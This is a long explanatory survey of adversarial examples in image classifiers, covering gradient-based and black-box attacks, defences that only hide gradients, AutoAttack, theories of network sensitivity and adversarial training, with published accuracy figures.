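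The choice of c matters even in the two-input example, where f equals s until the answer changes. With c = 0.3, the minimum lies near (0.038, 0.15), which the classifier still labels correctly. The search finds a misclassified input only when c reaches about 0.383. Carlini and Wagner find a suitable c by repeatedly halving the range of candidates. To keep pixel values between 0 and 1, they write each one as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and search over w, which can be any number.

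Carlini and Wagner tested their attack on 1,000 photographs that an ImageNet network had classified correctly. To produce any wrong answer, it needed changes with an average length of 0.32, compared with 0.91 for DeepFool. A version for the L∞ norm could make the network give every photograph a randomly chosen label, and the largest change to a pixel value averaged 0.006, or about 1.5 levels out of 255. A single sign step produced the chosen label for 2 per cent of the photographs at any step size. Carlini and Wagner also rounded the results to whole bytes, so every example can be saved as an ordinary image file. Their attack is usually 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones, but it never took more than a few minutes per image.

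### Attacks without the weights

Many companies let people query a network but keep its weights secret. An attacker can still compute adversarial examples for a substitute and use them against the original, as in the attack on the PDF filter. Szegedy and colleagues measured how well such examples transfer by training digit classifiers on two separate halves of a dataset. Perturbations computed for a network trained on one half raised the error rate of a network of the same design, trained on the other half, from about 2 per cent to 5.9 per cent. When they enlarged the perturbations from a root-mean-square change of 0.062 per pixel to 0.1, the error rate rose to 43 per cent. With Gaussian noise of that size, it was 2.7 per cent.

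Linear classifiers show why a larger perturbation helps. Suppose two of them have weight vectors w and w′, and ρ is the cosine of the angle between these vectors. A perturbation of length ε along w changes the second classifier's score by ε‖w′‖ρ, whereas random noise of the same length typically changes it by ε‖w′‖/√d. For CIFAR-10, a cosine of only 0.1 makes the perturbation along w about 5.5 times as effective as noise. It is still a tenth as effective as one computed for the second classifier, so the attacker needs a larger perturbation. Raising κ in the Carlini and Wagner attack helps in a similar way, because an example that misleads the substitute by a wide margin is more likely to transfer.

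The success of a transfer attack depends on how similar the substitute is to the target. Mądry and colleagues attacked their robust CIFAR-10 network, which had an accuracy of 87.3 per cent on unchanged images, with perturbations from two other networks. Perturbations from a separate copy trained in the same way reduced its accuracy to 64.2 per cent, while those from a copy with ordinary training reduced it only to 86.0 per cent. A transfer attack may therefore fail because its substitute was too different from the target.

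An attacker doesn't need a substitute model if the service returns scores. Two queries that differ in one input are enough to estimate the score's slope with respect to that input. In the two-input example, s is 0.1936 at (0.06, 0) and 0.1916 at (0.04, 0), so the slope is 0.002 / 0.02 = 0.1. Measuring every slope this way takes 6,144 queries for a CIFAR-10 picture and about 300,000 for a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. Practical attacks use fewer queries by changing many pixels at once and keeping the changes that help.

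An attacker can compute an adversarial example even when a service returns only the label. The attacker starts from a picture with a different label, blends it with the original, and repeatedly tests the midpoint to find the boundary between the two labels. The attacker then tests small changes near the boundary to find which way it slopes, and follows it towards the original picture.

### Defences that only hide the gradient

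Suppose the defender of the two-input classifier rounds both inputs to the nearest 0.1 before computing the score. Tiny changes to the input now have no effect, so nearly every slope is zero and PGD stays where it started. But rounding doesn't change the point (0, 0.2), which the classifier still gets wrong. An attacker who leaves out the rounding when computing slopes will find such a point easily. Making the gradient useless without removing the adversarial examples is called gradient masking.

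Something similar happened with defensive distillation, which reduced the success rate of existing attacks from 95 to 0.5 per cent. The developer trains a network, then trains a second one of the same design to reproduce the first one's probabilities. During training, the developer divides the scores by a constant such as 100 before applying the softmax function. The finished network skips this division, so its scores are about 100 times as large as usual. If the correct class usually leads a competitor by 10 points, the competitor's probability is around e⁻¹⁰, or 0.00005. After distillation the lead is about 1,000 points, and the computer rounds both the competitor's probability and the gradient of the loss to zero.

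Carlini and Wagner avoided the problem by using the scores directly, and their attack succeeded on every image. For random target classes on CIFAR-10, the perturbations had an average length of 0.60, compared with 0.33 on an ordinary network. Distillation had made the attack a little harder, but much less so than the original tests suggested.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from the ICLR 2018 conference. All had been reported as robust against attackers with full access to the network, but none had a proof. Seven depended on hidden gradients. Under new attacks within the original budgets, six of these failed completely and the seventh failed partly.

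| Defence | What it does | Images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Input transformations | Crops, compresses or rebuilds the picture | ImageNet | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Flags inputs at unusual distances from their neighbours | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Sets randomly chosen activations to zero | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
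| Random resizing and padding | Changes the picture's size and position at random | ImageNet | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Moves the picture towards a more probable one | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Replaces the picture with a similar one from an image generator | Handwritten digits | 55% |
| Adversarial training | Trains on adversarial examples computed afresh | CIFAR-10 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | Adds adversarial examples computed for an earlier network | CIFAR-10 | 15% |

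The perturbation budgets differ between rows, so the table does not rank the defences. Some developers had combined their defence with adversarial training, but the table gives the result for the defence alone. The last two methods do not hide gradients, and Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the published figures for either.

Thermometer encoding resembles the rounding example. With ten levels, a pixel value of 0.66 becomes 1111110000, and a small change to the pixel usually leaves these digits the same. Athalye and colleagues used the real encoding to compute the network's output but replaced it with a smooth function when they calculated the gradient. JPEG compression returns nearly the same picture, so for the gradient they treated its output as equal to its input.

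Attacking a random defence requires a different approach, because a gradient computed for one random draw may be wrong for the next. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over several draws, and ten were enough against activation pruning. Its developers had tested it with only one gradient step. The developers of random resizing had dismissed an attack over many random choices as computationally impossible, and reported an accuracy of 32.8 per cent under their strongest attack. Averaging the gradient reduced that accuracy to zero.

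PixelDefend and Defense-GAN process each picture through a long chain of computations, and multiplying the slopes along it makes them very small or very large. The smooth substitute worked against PixelDefend. For Defense-GAN, Athalye and colleagues showed that the image generator can produce adversarial examples, so even a perfect version of the defence would let them through. The actual defence reconstructs pictures imperfectly, which interfered with the attack and limited its success to 45 per cent.

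Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training already had a reported accuracy of 80 per cent under direct attack but only 67 per cent against perturbations transferred from another network. An attacker with the weights can do anything that one without them can, so the direct attack must have missed adversarial examples. The new attack reduced accuracy to 30 per cent, which is worse than adversarial training achieves on its own. An evaluation is also suspect if one step works better than many, if random sampling finds mistakes that PGD misses, or if a larger budget brings no more success. With an L∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every picture into the same uniform grey, yet Mądry and colleagues point to a paper that reported 70 per cent accuracy at a budget of 0.7.

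A single successful attack refutes a claim of robustness, but a failed attack may only have been badly suited to the defence. Athalye and colleagues therefore call for adaptive evaluation, in which developers design new attacks on the finished defence using everything known about it. Developers should also count an image as robust only if every attack on it fails. If two attacks each succeed on a different half of the images, measured accuracy is 50 per cent against either attack alone but zero against both.

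### AutoAttack

Designing a new attack for every defence takes skill, and results from different laboratories are hard to compare. In *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a common minimum test. It runs four attacks that need no tuning by the user.

Two of them are versions of PGD that choose their own step size. They start with large steps, and when progress stalls they halve the step and return to the best point so far. One version raises the ordinary loss. The other aims at several wrong classes in turn and uses a ratio of score differences, which in its basic form is

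(score of y − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score).

Multiplying all scores by 100 leaves this ratio unchanged, so the scaling behind defensive distillation has no effect on it. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation. Like DeepFool, it treats the boundary as flat around the current point, but it keeps pulling the search back towards the original image. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It changes random square areas of the image and keeps the changes that bring the network closer to a mistake, so it can expose a defence that merely hides its gradient.

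Croce and Hein tested more than 50 published defences and, for all but one, measured a lower robust accuracy than the developers had reported. Salvatore and colleagues note that RobustBench, a public leaderboard, now scores networks with AutoAttack. A fixed set of attacks still can't replace one adapted to the specific defence, because a developer may build a defence, even by accident, that withstands only AutoAttack's four attacks.

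### What the path of an attack reveals

An attack with many steps also leaves a record of how the loss and gradient changed along the way. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) asked whether that record can measure robustness. The experiment used small greyscale pictures of clothing and three copies of a small network. One copy had ordinary training, and the other two were trained on attacks with budgets of 0.1 and 0.2. Under PGD with 20 steps and a budget of 0.2, these two had robust accuracies of 8.35 and 68.24 per cent, but their average losses along the path looked similar, ending at 0.388 and 0.440.

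Durgule concludes that loss curves do not reliably reveal robustness. But the curves come from attacks with a budget of 0.1, where the two networks have similar robust accuracies, 73.0 and 75.3 per cent, so similar curves are to be expected. They show only that loss curves at one budget are weak evidence of robustness at a larger one.

Durgule measured the cosine between the gradients at successive steps of the attack, which is close to 1 when the attack keeps moving in the same direction. At the first step, the cosine averaged 0.76 for one network and 0.20 for the other. The two networks were about equally robust at that budget, so a steady gradient direction is a poor indicator of robustness.

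Durgule learned more from the step at which the network first made a mistake. The ordinary network typically failed after one step, while the network trained with the larger budget still classified many pictures correctly after all twenty. Recording this step is close to measuring robust accuracy and has the same weakness. If a defence hides its gradient, the loss can level off and the network can classify the picture correctly at every step, even though an adversarial example lies nearby.

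### Vision-language models

The same methods apply to models that connect pictures with text. CLIP, a widely used example, turns a picture and a caption into two vectors and computes their cosine similarity. To classify a picture, it compares the picture with captions such as "a photo of a cat" and picks the caption with the highest similarity. An attacker can use this similarity in place of a class score.

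Salvatore and colleagues repeated their random-pixel experiment on CLIP, adjusting the pixels until the image's cosine similarity with a caption reached 0.6. Real photographs usually reach only about 0.3 with a short, fitting caption, and random noise about 0.25. The resulting images varied in more than 135,000 of the 150,528 possible directions, compared with about 20 for real photographs of one kind of scene. A caption of random letters gave much the same result as a meaningful one.

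The measurement shows that training CLIP on a huge collection of captioned pictures has not made its scores hard to manipulate. By following the gradient, an attacker can find images that CLIP scores twice as high against a caption as a real photograph, even when the caption is meaningless. Because these images began as noise, the measurement does not give CLIP's robust accuracy on photographs at a stated perturbation budget.

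## Why trained networks are so sensitive

Gradient attacks succeed against almost every network given only ordinary training, so researchers have looked for a general cause. Some blame the way networks compute, others the patterns in the training data, and others the geometry of spaces with thousands of dimensions.

### Small effects that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that deep networks are sensitive because they are nearly linear. Earlier explanations had attributed the sensitivity to extreme nonlinearity, which might leave countless small pockets of wrong answers scattered between a network's training images. Networks train more easily when their layers behave almost linearly, so engineers choose components that do. For example, a layer that replaces negative numbers with zero is exactly linear until one of its numbers changes sign. In a nearly linear network, as in a linear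 classifier, thousands of tiny changes to pixel values can add up to a large change in the score.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" tested whether networks respond almost linearly to changes in their input by moving pictures of handwritten digits further and further along the direction of a single sign step. The class scores followed nearly straight lines, and the answer stayed wrong over a wide range of step sizes. If the misclassified inputs lay in small, scattered pockets, the answer would have kept switching. One step with an L∞ budget of 0.25 made a deep network misclassify 89.4 per cent of the digits. Such a budget would ruin a photograph, but people can still read the digits because they are almost purely black and white.

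Linearity may also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Different networks trained for the same task might all resemble the linear classifier that the same data would produce. Goodfellow and colleagues computed adversarial digits for a deep network and tested a linear classifier on them. When both were wrong, they gave the same wrong class 84.6 per cent of the time. A strongly nonlinear network, which gives high scores only near certain stored points, matched the deep network's wrong class in 54.3 per cent of the cases where both were wrong. Averaging twelve separately trained networks still left an error rate of 91.1 per cent under attack, so the mistakes are not just quirks of one training run.

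Real networks are less linear than this argument requires. Salvatore and colleagues note that multi-step attacks beat single-step ones, which would not happen if the network were linear around each picture. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) adds that less linear classifiers have not turned out to be more robust.

The argument is incomplete even for linear classifiers. Suppose a classifier separates bright pictures from dark ones by comparing the average pixel value with 0.5. An attacker who can change each pixel by at most 8/255 can shift that average by only about 0.03, however many pixels there are, so a picture with an average of 0.7 will still be classified as bright. Many dimensions make a linear classifier fragile only if it relies on differences between classes that are small at each pixel.

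### Patterns that predict the class but are easy to reverse

Ilyas and colleagues argue that networks do rely on such differences, because they help to predict the class. Suppose there are two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and let f(x) measure how strongly a pattern appears in picture x, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. The pattern is useful if

the average of y · f(x) is above zero.

It is robust if it stays useful when an attacker chooses the worst perturbation for every picture:

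the average of the smallest y · f(x + δ) within the budget is above zero.

A non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second.

For example, suppose a fixed pattern of +1s and −1s covers the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture. Pictures of one class contain 0.01 times this pattern, pictures of the other contain −0.01 times it, and each value also varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1. Nobody could see the pattern. But a classifier that multiplies each value by the pattern's sign and adds the results gets about +31 for one class and −31 for the other, with a standard deviation of 5.5, so it would make fewer than one mistake in 10 million pictures. An attacker can reverse the pattern by changing each value by 0.02, or about 5 levels out of 255.

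Random noise does less damage to the pattern. With noise of standard deviation 0.5 added to every value, the classifier is still right 86 per cent of the time. If the pattern were ten times as strong, the classifier would make almost no mistakes. A network that depends on faint patterns therefore loses accuracy at noise levels that a network using stronger patterns could tolerate, including when the noise is added to hide private details.

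Training favours faint patterns if they are reliable. Ilyas and colleagues prove this for normally distributed classes, where the most accurate classifier weights each independent measurement by its mean divided by its variance. Suppose one measurement averages ±1, depending on the class, with a standard deviation of 1, and another averages ±0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.05. Their weights are then 1 and 40. Using both measurements instead of only the first raises accuracy from 84 to 98.7 per cent, but it reduces the change needed to flip the answer in a typical case from 1 to about 0.125.

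To find out whether real photographs contain non-robust features, Ilyas and colleagues ran the following experiment.

1. They trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. For every training picture they chose a new class, either at random or by a fixed rule that moved each class to the next one in the list, so that every cat became a "deer".
3. They used 100 steps of PGD to push the picture towards the new class, with an L2 budget of 0.5. Spread evenly over the picture, this is a change of about 2.3 levels per pixel value.
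4. They stored the perturbed picture under its new label. To a person it still showed a cat, so the label looked like a mistake.
5. They trained a new network from scratch on these pictures alone, and tested it on the original test pictures with their correct labels.

They repeated the experiment on nine groups of ImageNet classes, with an L2 budget of 3.

| Training pictures | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, ImageNet groups |
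|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, new class chosen by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10 per cent on CIFAR-10. The new network had never seen a correctly labelled picture, so it must have learned from the perturbations, and what it learned must also be present in ordinary photographs. The fixed rule is the harder test, because a network that learned from these pictures what cats look like would call every test cat a deer and score close to zero.

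This result counts against the idea that adversarial examples come only from overfitting, because accidents of one training set would not help with new pictures. It also gives a reason why adversarial examples transfer between networks, since networks trained on similar data will pick up similar patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five types of network on the pictures relabelled by the fixed rule. The original network's adversarial examples most often fooled the types that had learned most from those pictures.

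But some adversarial examples contain no such patterns. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) and got similar accuracies of 62.0 and 33.4 per cent. They then computed perturbations that fooled one network but did not change the answers of other networks trained in the same way from different starting weights. Training on these gave accuracies of only 11.3 and 7.8 per cent, about the level of guessing. They call these examples bugs. Small changes to the image also undo them more easily. After a random flip, crop, rotation or colour change, the attacked network returned to the correct answer 86 per cent of the time, whereas ordinary adversarial examples kept the attacker's label in 95 per cent of cases.

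Crawford and colleagues estimated how common bugs are by measuring how far each successful perturbation moved the average output of four other copies of the network. At a budget of 1/255, 64.3 per cent of the perturbations moved that average by less than a tenth of the typical difference between real pictures of the two classes. The share fell to 14.5 per cent at 5/255 and to 0.2 per cent at the usual 8/255. Non-robust features therefore seem to account for most adversarial examples at the budgets researchers normally use. The measure is indirect, though, because it counts any perturbation that affects the other copies as a non-robust feature, and networks could share a weakness for other reasons.

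Sharpness-aware minimisation provides better evidence that the two weaknesses are separate, because it affects only one of them. This training method looks for weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. It reduced the share of bugs at 1/255 from 64.3 to 27.8 per cent. But the smallest perturbation that manipulated non-robust features still had an average L∞ norm of 0.013, the same as after ordinary training. Training on attacks raised that average to 0.051.

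Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove non-robust features from the data. For each picture, they took the feature vector from a network trained to resist attacks, then adjusted an unrelated picture until its feature vector nearly matched. A network trained normally on the adjusted pictures had a robust accuracy of 21.9 per cent at an L2 budget of 0.5, compared with zero for one trained on a control set made with an ordinary network. The data therefore cause part of the weakness. But the method works only partly. In the replication by Crawford and colleagues, robust accuracy at an L∞ budget of 8/255 was 2.0 per cent, and the new network again used non-robust features.

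### Distances in high-dimensional spaces

Other researchers have asked whether any classifier could avoid adversarial examples. In a space with many dimensions, most points lie close to any set that is not extremely small. On a sphere of radius 1 in d dimensions, a cap that covers 1 per cent of the surface begins only about 2.33/√d above the equator, so at least half of all points are within that distance of it. For d = 3,072, the distance is 0.042. Any other set covering 1 per cent of the surface has at least as many points within a given distance of it as the cap does. In *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) concluded that a classifier that gets 1 per cent of the sphere wrong must have an error close to most of the points it classifies correctly. Ford and colleagues later applied the same reasoning to noisy copies of an image.

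Shafahi and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, covered classifiers that make no mistakes on clean pictures. They treated pictures as points in a cube whose sides run from 0 to 1, and assumed that the classifier assigns less than half of the cube to the class in question. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, give the corrected bound. With at least the probability

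1 − U · e^(−πε²) / (2πε),

a random picture of the class is either already misclassified or has an adversarial example within an L2 distance of ε. Here U is the highest density of the class anywhere in the cube. If its pictures are spread evenly over the whole cube, U is 1, and the probability at ε = 1 is at least 99.3 per cent. Two random points in the CIFAR-10 cube are about 22.6 apart, so a distance of 1 is small.

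But real pictures are not spread evenly. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues drew the smallest box around each class, aligned with the directions in which its pictures vary most. For food photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, the average class fitted into a box with a volume of about e^(−2,500). The density inside must then be at least e^(2,500), and the bound gives no information until ε exceeds about 28, more than the distance between two random points. The boxes also shrank rapidly as the resolution rose.

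These volumes are rough estimates. With only a few hundred photographs per class, the researchers had to create tens of thousands of rotated, cropped and filtered copies to calculate a volume at all. The true classes may well be more spread out. The result removes a proof that robustness is impossible, but it does not show that a robust classifier exists. For that, the classes must be far enough apart, which Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues did not test because it is intractable for real images.

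They also trained separate networks on the same pictures at different resolutions and found that attacks became easier as the resolution rose. For one network trained to resist attacks, the root-mean-square change needed to fool it on 90 per cent of vegetable-seed pictures fell from 6.6 levels at 64 by 64 pixels to 1.2 levels at 400 by 400. The L2 norm of that change rose only slightly, from about 2.9 to 3.2, but the change was spread over 39 times as many values. Near-linearity would also produce this result, so the experiment does not show that the geometry of the data is responsible.

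### Networks before training

A network is sensitive even before training, when its weights are random numbers. In a fully connected network, every activation depends on all those in the layer before. Several theorems since 2020 show that such networks, with random weights, have adversarial examples roughly ‖x‖/√d away from a picture x.

Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, extend this to convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in a picture. Their network has one output, whose sign decides between two classes. They prove that, with a probability of at least 95 per cent over the random weights, a single gradient step of bounded length flips the sign. The proof rests on three facts, each of which holds with high probability for suitable constants a and C:

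- The score of the picture lies between −a and a.
- The gradient of the score has a length of at least C.
- Within a distance of 2a/C from the picture, the gradient changes by at most C/3.

The gradient therefore has a length of at least 2C/3 throughout that neighbourhood. Following it for a distance of 2a/C changes the score by at least (2a/C) · (2C/3) = 4a/3, which is more than a, so the score's sign flips.

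For a CIFAR-10 picture with typical pixel values around 0.5, ‖x‖/√d is also about 0.5, the same as the L2 budget in the relabelling experiment. The comparison is rough because the theorem leaves a constant factor unspecified. The theorem also requires a fixed number of layers, limits on how their width changes, and a smooth activation function, which excludes the common ReLU function that sets negative numbers to zero.

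The main limitation of these theorems is that they cover networks with random weights, which nobody uses because their answers carry no information about the picture. Training could in principle remove the initial sensitivity. The theorems suggest that ordinary training fails to do so, but they prove nothing about trained weights.

### Too little data or too small a network

Robustness may require more data than accuracy. Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, describe a simple classification problem in which one example is enough to train an accurate classifier, but a robust one needs on the order of √d examples, where d is the number of input dimensions. Ilyas and colleagues consider this compatible with their explanation, because a classifier that ignores non-robust features gets less information from each picture and so needs more pictures.

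It may also require a larger network. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant L, the largest ratio between a change in a function's output and the length of the change in its input. They consider n training examples whose labels are partly random, and a network with p weights. If the network fits the training labels more closely than their random part should allow, then L must be at least on the order of

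√(nd/p),

for inputs scaled to a length of about 1.

The proof assumes that a smooth function takes nearly the same value on almost all of the data, as it does on a high-dimensional sphere. The probability that such a function matches n random labels is roughly e^(−nd/L²). A network with p weights can represent roughly e^p clearly different functions. For one of them to match the labels, p must be at least about nd/L².

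About n weights can be enough to fit n examples, but fitting them smoothly takes at least about n · d, where d is the number of values in each input. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 values each, so a smooth fit would take about 154 million weights. The requirement is much lower if photographs vary in far fewer than 3,072 directions. A network with more than enough weights to be smooth can still be fragile, because ordinary training does not optimize for smoothness.

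### Concepts that share directions

A layer with 500 activations has room for only 500 directions at right angles to each other, but a network may need to represent thousands of concepts. Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied networks that solve this problem by letting the directions overlap, and suggested that the overlap might cause adversarial examples. If concept i is present with strength aᵢ and has the direction vᵢ, the network's reading for concept j is

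aⱼ + the sum of aᵢ · (vᵢ·vⱼ) over all other concepts i.

An ordinary picture contains few concepts, so the sum stays small. But an attacker can activate many at once. If 100 concepts each have a strength of 0.1 and an overlap of 0.1 with concept j, together they add 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 to the reading, as if concept j were fully present.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, trained small networks to compress 100 numbers into 20 activations and then reconstruct them. When fewer numbers were active at a time, the networks represented more of them and generally became more vulnerable to attack. Training on attacks made the networks less vulnerable and reduced the overlap between the numbers' representations.

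Nobody can yet set the amount of overlap in a real network, so Gorton and Lewis tested only whether robustness affects it. For ImageNet networks trained to resist attacks of different sizes, they trained a second model to rebuild each network's activations from a small number of active concepts. This worked better for the more robust networks, which suggests less overlap. But a network that ignores non-robust features has fewer concepts to represent, so its activations would be easier to rebuild even if overlap had nothing to do with its robustness.

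*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) studies networks on a task where the correct answer is always known. Each input lists evidence for several classes, and the right class is the one with the most evidence in total. A linear network with as many hidden activations as classes had no adversarial examples in 1,000 attempts. With fewer activations, the directions representing the classes had to overlap, and attacks succeeded. Whether an attack on one network transferred, meaning it also fooled another, depended on the training data. When the evidence for different classes was unrelated, separately trained networks arranged their directions differently and only 5 per cent of attacks transferred. When it was strongly correlated, the networks were forced into nearly the same arrangement and 98 per cent transferred.

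Stevinson and colleagues then trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer just before the final classifier. When that layer had two activations for the ten classes, the overlap between class directions predicted how an attack would disturb the scores of the classes it was not aimed at, with an average correlation of 0.89. With ten activations, the correlation was 0.16. Ordinary CIFAR-10 networks have hundreds of activations in that layer, so their ten class directions need not overlap much, yet these networks are still easy to attack. Overlap in earlier layers might be responsible, but the experiment did not measure it. The correlation also describes only what happens after the feature vector has moved, not why a tiny change to the pixels moves it so far. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that overlap is enough to cause adversarial examples, but they do not claim that it is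 necessary.

### How many directions a class takes up

Salvatore and colleagues put the blame on the huge variety of images that a network accepts as members of a class. They used the random-pixel method described earlier to produce many images that a network confidently assigns to one class, and calculated the variance of these images in every direction. If λ₁ to λ_d are the variances along the principal directions, the participation ratio is

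(λ₁ + … + λ_d)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_d²).

Images that vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others have a ratio of 10. The ratio was about 10 for real photographs of one class and about 3,060, out of a possible 3,072, for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network. A second method, based on the distances from each image to its two nearest neighbours, gave about 20 for the photographs and at least 500 for the network.

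Salvatore and colleagues argue that a region extending in so many directions must come close to every picture. They illustrate this with a toy model in which the region is an ellipsoid with k dimensions. The average squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid is about

(d − k)/6 + max(0, √(k/6) − R)²,

where R is the root-mean-square length of its half-axes. In their simulation, the squared distance fell from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for one with all 3,072 dimensions. Even the second figure means a distance of about 7, four times the largest L2 norm that an L∞ budget of 8/255 allows. The toy model therefore accounts for a trend, but not for perturbations as small as the ones attackers find.

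Salvatore and colleagues next compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks with robust accuracies from zero to more than 70 per cent. The more robust networks had lower participation ratios, down to about 250, and their class regions were further from random images. Most of the sampled images still looked like noise, but in one network with 71 per cent robust accuracy, the samples for "horse", "dog" and "deer" were recognisable. These classes had participation ratios of only 80 to 140. The same relationship between robustness and dimension appeared on ImageNet.

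The sampling method may explain part of this correlation. Random pixels vary about equally in all 3,072 directions. If a tiny change is enough to make a sensitive network confidently classify noise as a cat, the sampled images are still almost the same noise, so their participation ratio must be close to 3,072. For a robust network, the images must change much more and can become more alike in the process. A high ratio could therefore result from sensitivity rather than cause it. The ratio also measures how many directions the images spread across, not how much of the space they fill, so the surface of a sphere has the highest possible ratio even though it has no volume.

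### Where the explanations agree and conflict

Several of these causes can act in the same network. Its random starting weights make it sensitive, and ordinary training reinforces any pattern that predicts the class, however faint. Because the layers are nearly linear, a faint pattern across thousands of pixels can then determine the output. Too little data or too few weights make it harder for the network to learn a smoother function.

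The explanations differ on whether a robust classifier can exist. Under the assumptions of Shafahi and colleagues, even a perfect classifier has adversarial examples close to almost every picture. If the cause is instead non-robust features or overlapping concepts, a classifier could avoid adversarial examples. Human vision supports the second view, because perturbations that mislead a network barely affect people's answers.

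Ilyas and colleagues and Stevinson and colleagues also disagree about what makes a pattern fragile. Ilyas and colleagues argue that the pattern is faint in the data, so any network that uses it will be vulnerable. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same pattern could be robust in a network that stores it at right angles to the directions that matter for the decision. Giving a network room for more separate directions should then make it more robust, though this would not protect against an attacker who can reverse the pattern in the pixels themselves. The relabelling experiment supports the view of Ilyas and colleagues because it shows that perturbations contain information about real photographs. Gorton and Lewis reply that perturbations that exploit overlap between directions would also contain useful information, but they offered this explanation after the result was known.

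Salvatore and colleagues expect that networks won't become robust until they accept a much narrower range of images for each class. So far they have only compared existing networks, whose developers were not trying to narrow that range. Training a network directly to narrow it, without showing the network any attacks, would test whether a lower dimension makes it robust.

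## Training on adversarial examples

The defence that has held up best does show the network attacks. In adversarial training, a program attacks the network throughout training and adjusts the weights so that the network classifies the attacked images correctly. Mądry and colleagues express the goal by putting the attacker's problem inside the trainer's:

choose θ to minimise the average, over all images, of the maximum of loss(θ, x + δ, y) over every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

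If the maximum loss for an image is below ln 2 (about 0.69), the true class keeps a probability above one half under every allowed perturbation, so no attack within the budget can succeed. But nobody can compute this maximum exactly for a large network. The training program has to use the worst perturbation it can find, and a low loss on that perturbation doesn't guarantee that every other attack will fail.

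### The training loop

For CIFAR-10, with an L∞ budget of 8/255, the program of Mądry and colleagues repeats four steps:

1. Take a batch of training images and add a random perturbation within the budget to each.
2. Improve the perturbations with seven steps of projected gradient descent, each of size 2/255, against the network's current weights.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, using the perturbed images and their original labels.
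4. Move the weights a small step in the direction that lowers this loss, and discard the perturbations.

The third step treats the perturbation as fixed, even though new weights also change which perturbation is worst. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation, justifies this. At a maximum, shifting the perturbation slightly has almost no effect on the loss, so the gradient with respect to the weights at the worst perturbation is also the gradient of the worst-case loss. The theorem assumes a smooth loss and an exact maximum. Neither assumption holds here, but the loss on attacked images still fell steadily during training.

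The network also has to be large enough. When Mądry and colleagues trained small digit classifiers on strong attacks, the networks gave every image the same label, although ordinary training would have made them accurate.

### Why a weak attack is not enough

In the two-input example, a single full-size step ended at (−0.15, 0.2), where the classifier was right, and missed the mistake at (0, 0.2). Training only on the results of such steps does little to correct that mistake. It can even make the problem worse by causing unintended gradient masking, in which the loss function curves so that single steps miss the adversarial examples. This lowers the training loss without removing any of those examples.

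Mądry and colleagues trained networks on adversarial examples made with a single gradient-sign step and a large perturbation budget. The networks had no robustness against multi-step attacks and also did badly on unchanged images. With a small budget, the loss is often nearly linear within the allowed range, so a single step works almost as well as many.

*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compares the two methods on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. At the smallest budget, robust accuracy was 22.7 per cent with one-step training and 23.8 per cent with ten-step training. At the largest budget, it fell to zero with one-step training and 4.1 per cent with ten-step training. More steps do not rule out gradient masking. *Auto-ART* (2026) notes that TRADES, a popular variant with separate loss terms for clean and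 attacked images, can also mask gradients under some settings.

### What the method achieves

The network of Mądry and colleagues had a robust accuracy of 44.0 per cent under AutoAttack on an early version of the leaderboard in RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, from about the end of 2020. Four other published defences there scored below 2 per cent, although each classified at least 89 per cent of clean pictures correctly.

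Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) raised the CIFAR-10 record to 73.7 per cent in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. When Bunzel (2026) reviewed the leaderboard in July 2026 in *VanillaBench*, the top entry had reached 75.3 per cent, and no entry was newer than 2024. The highest published figure for ImageNet appears to be 71.0 per cent, from Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*. All the figures below come from AutoAttack.

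| Images and L∞ budget | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Mądry and colleagues, published in 2018 | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Leaderboard's best, about end of 2020 | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Leaderboard's best, July 2026 | 93.6% | 75.3% |
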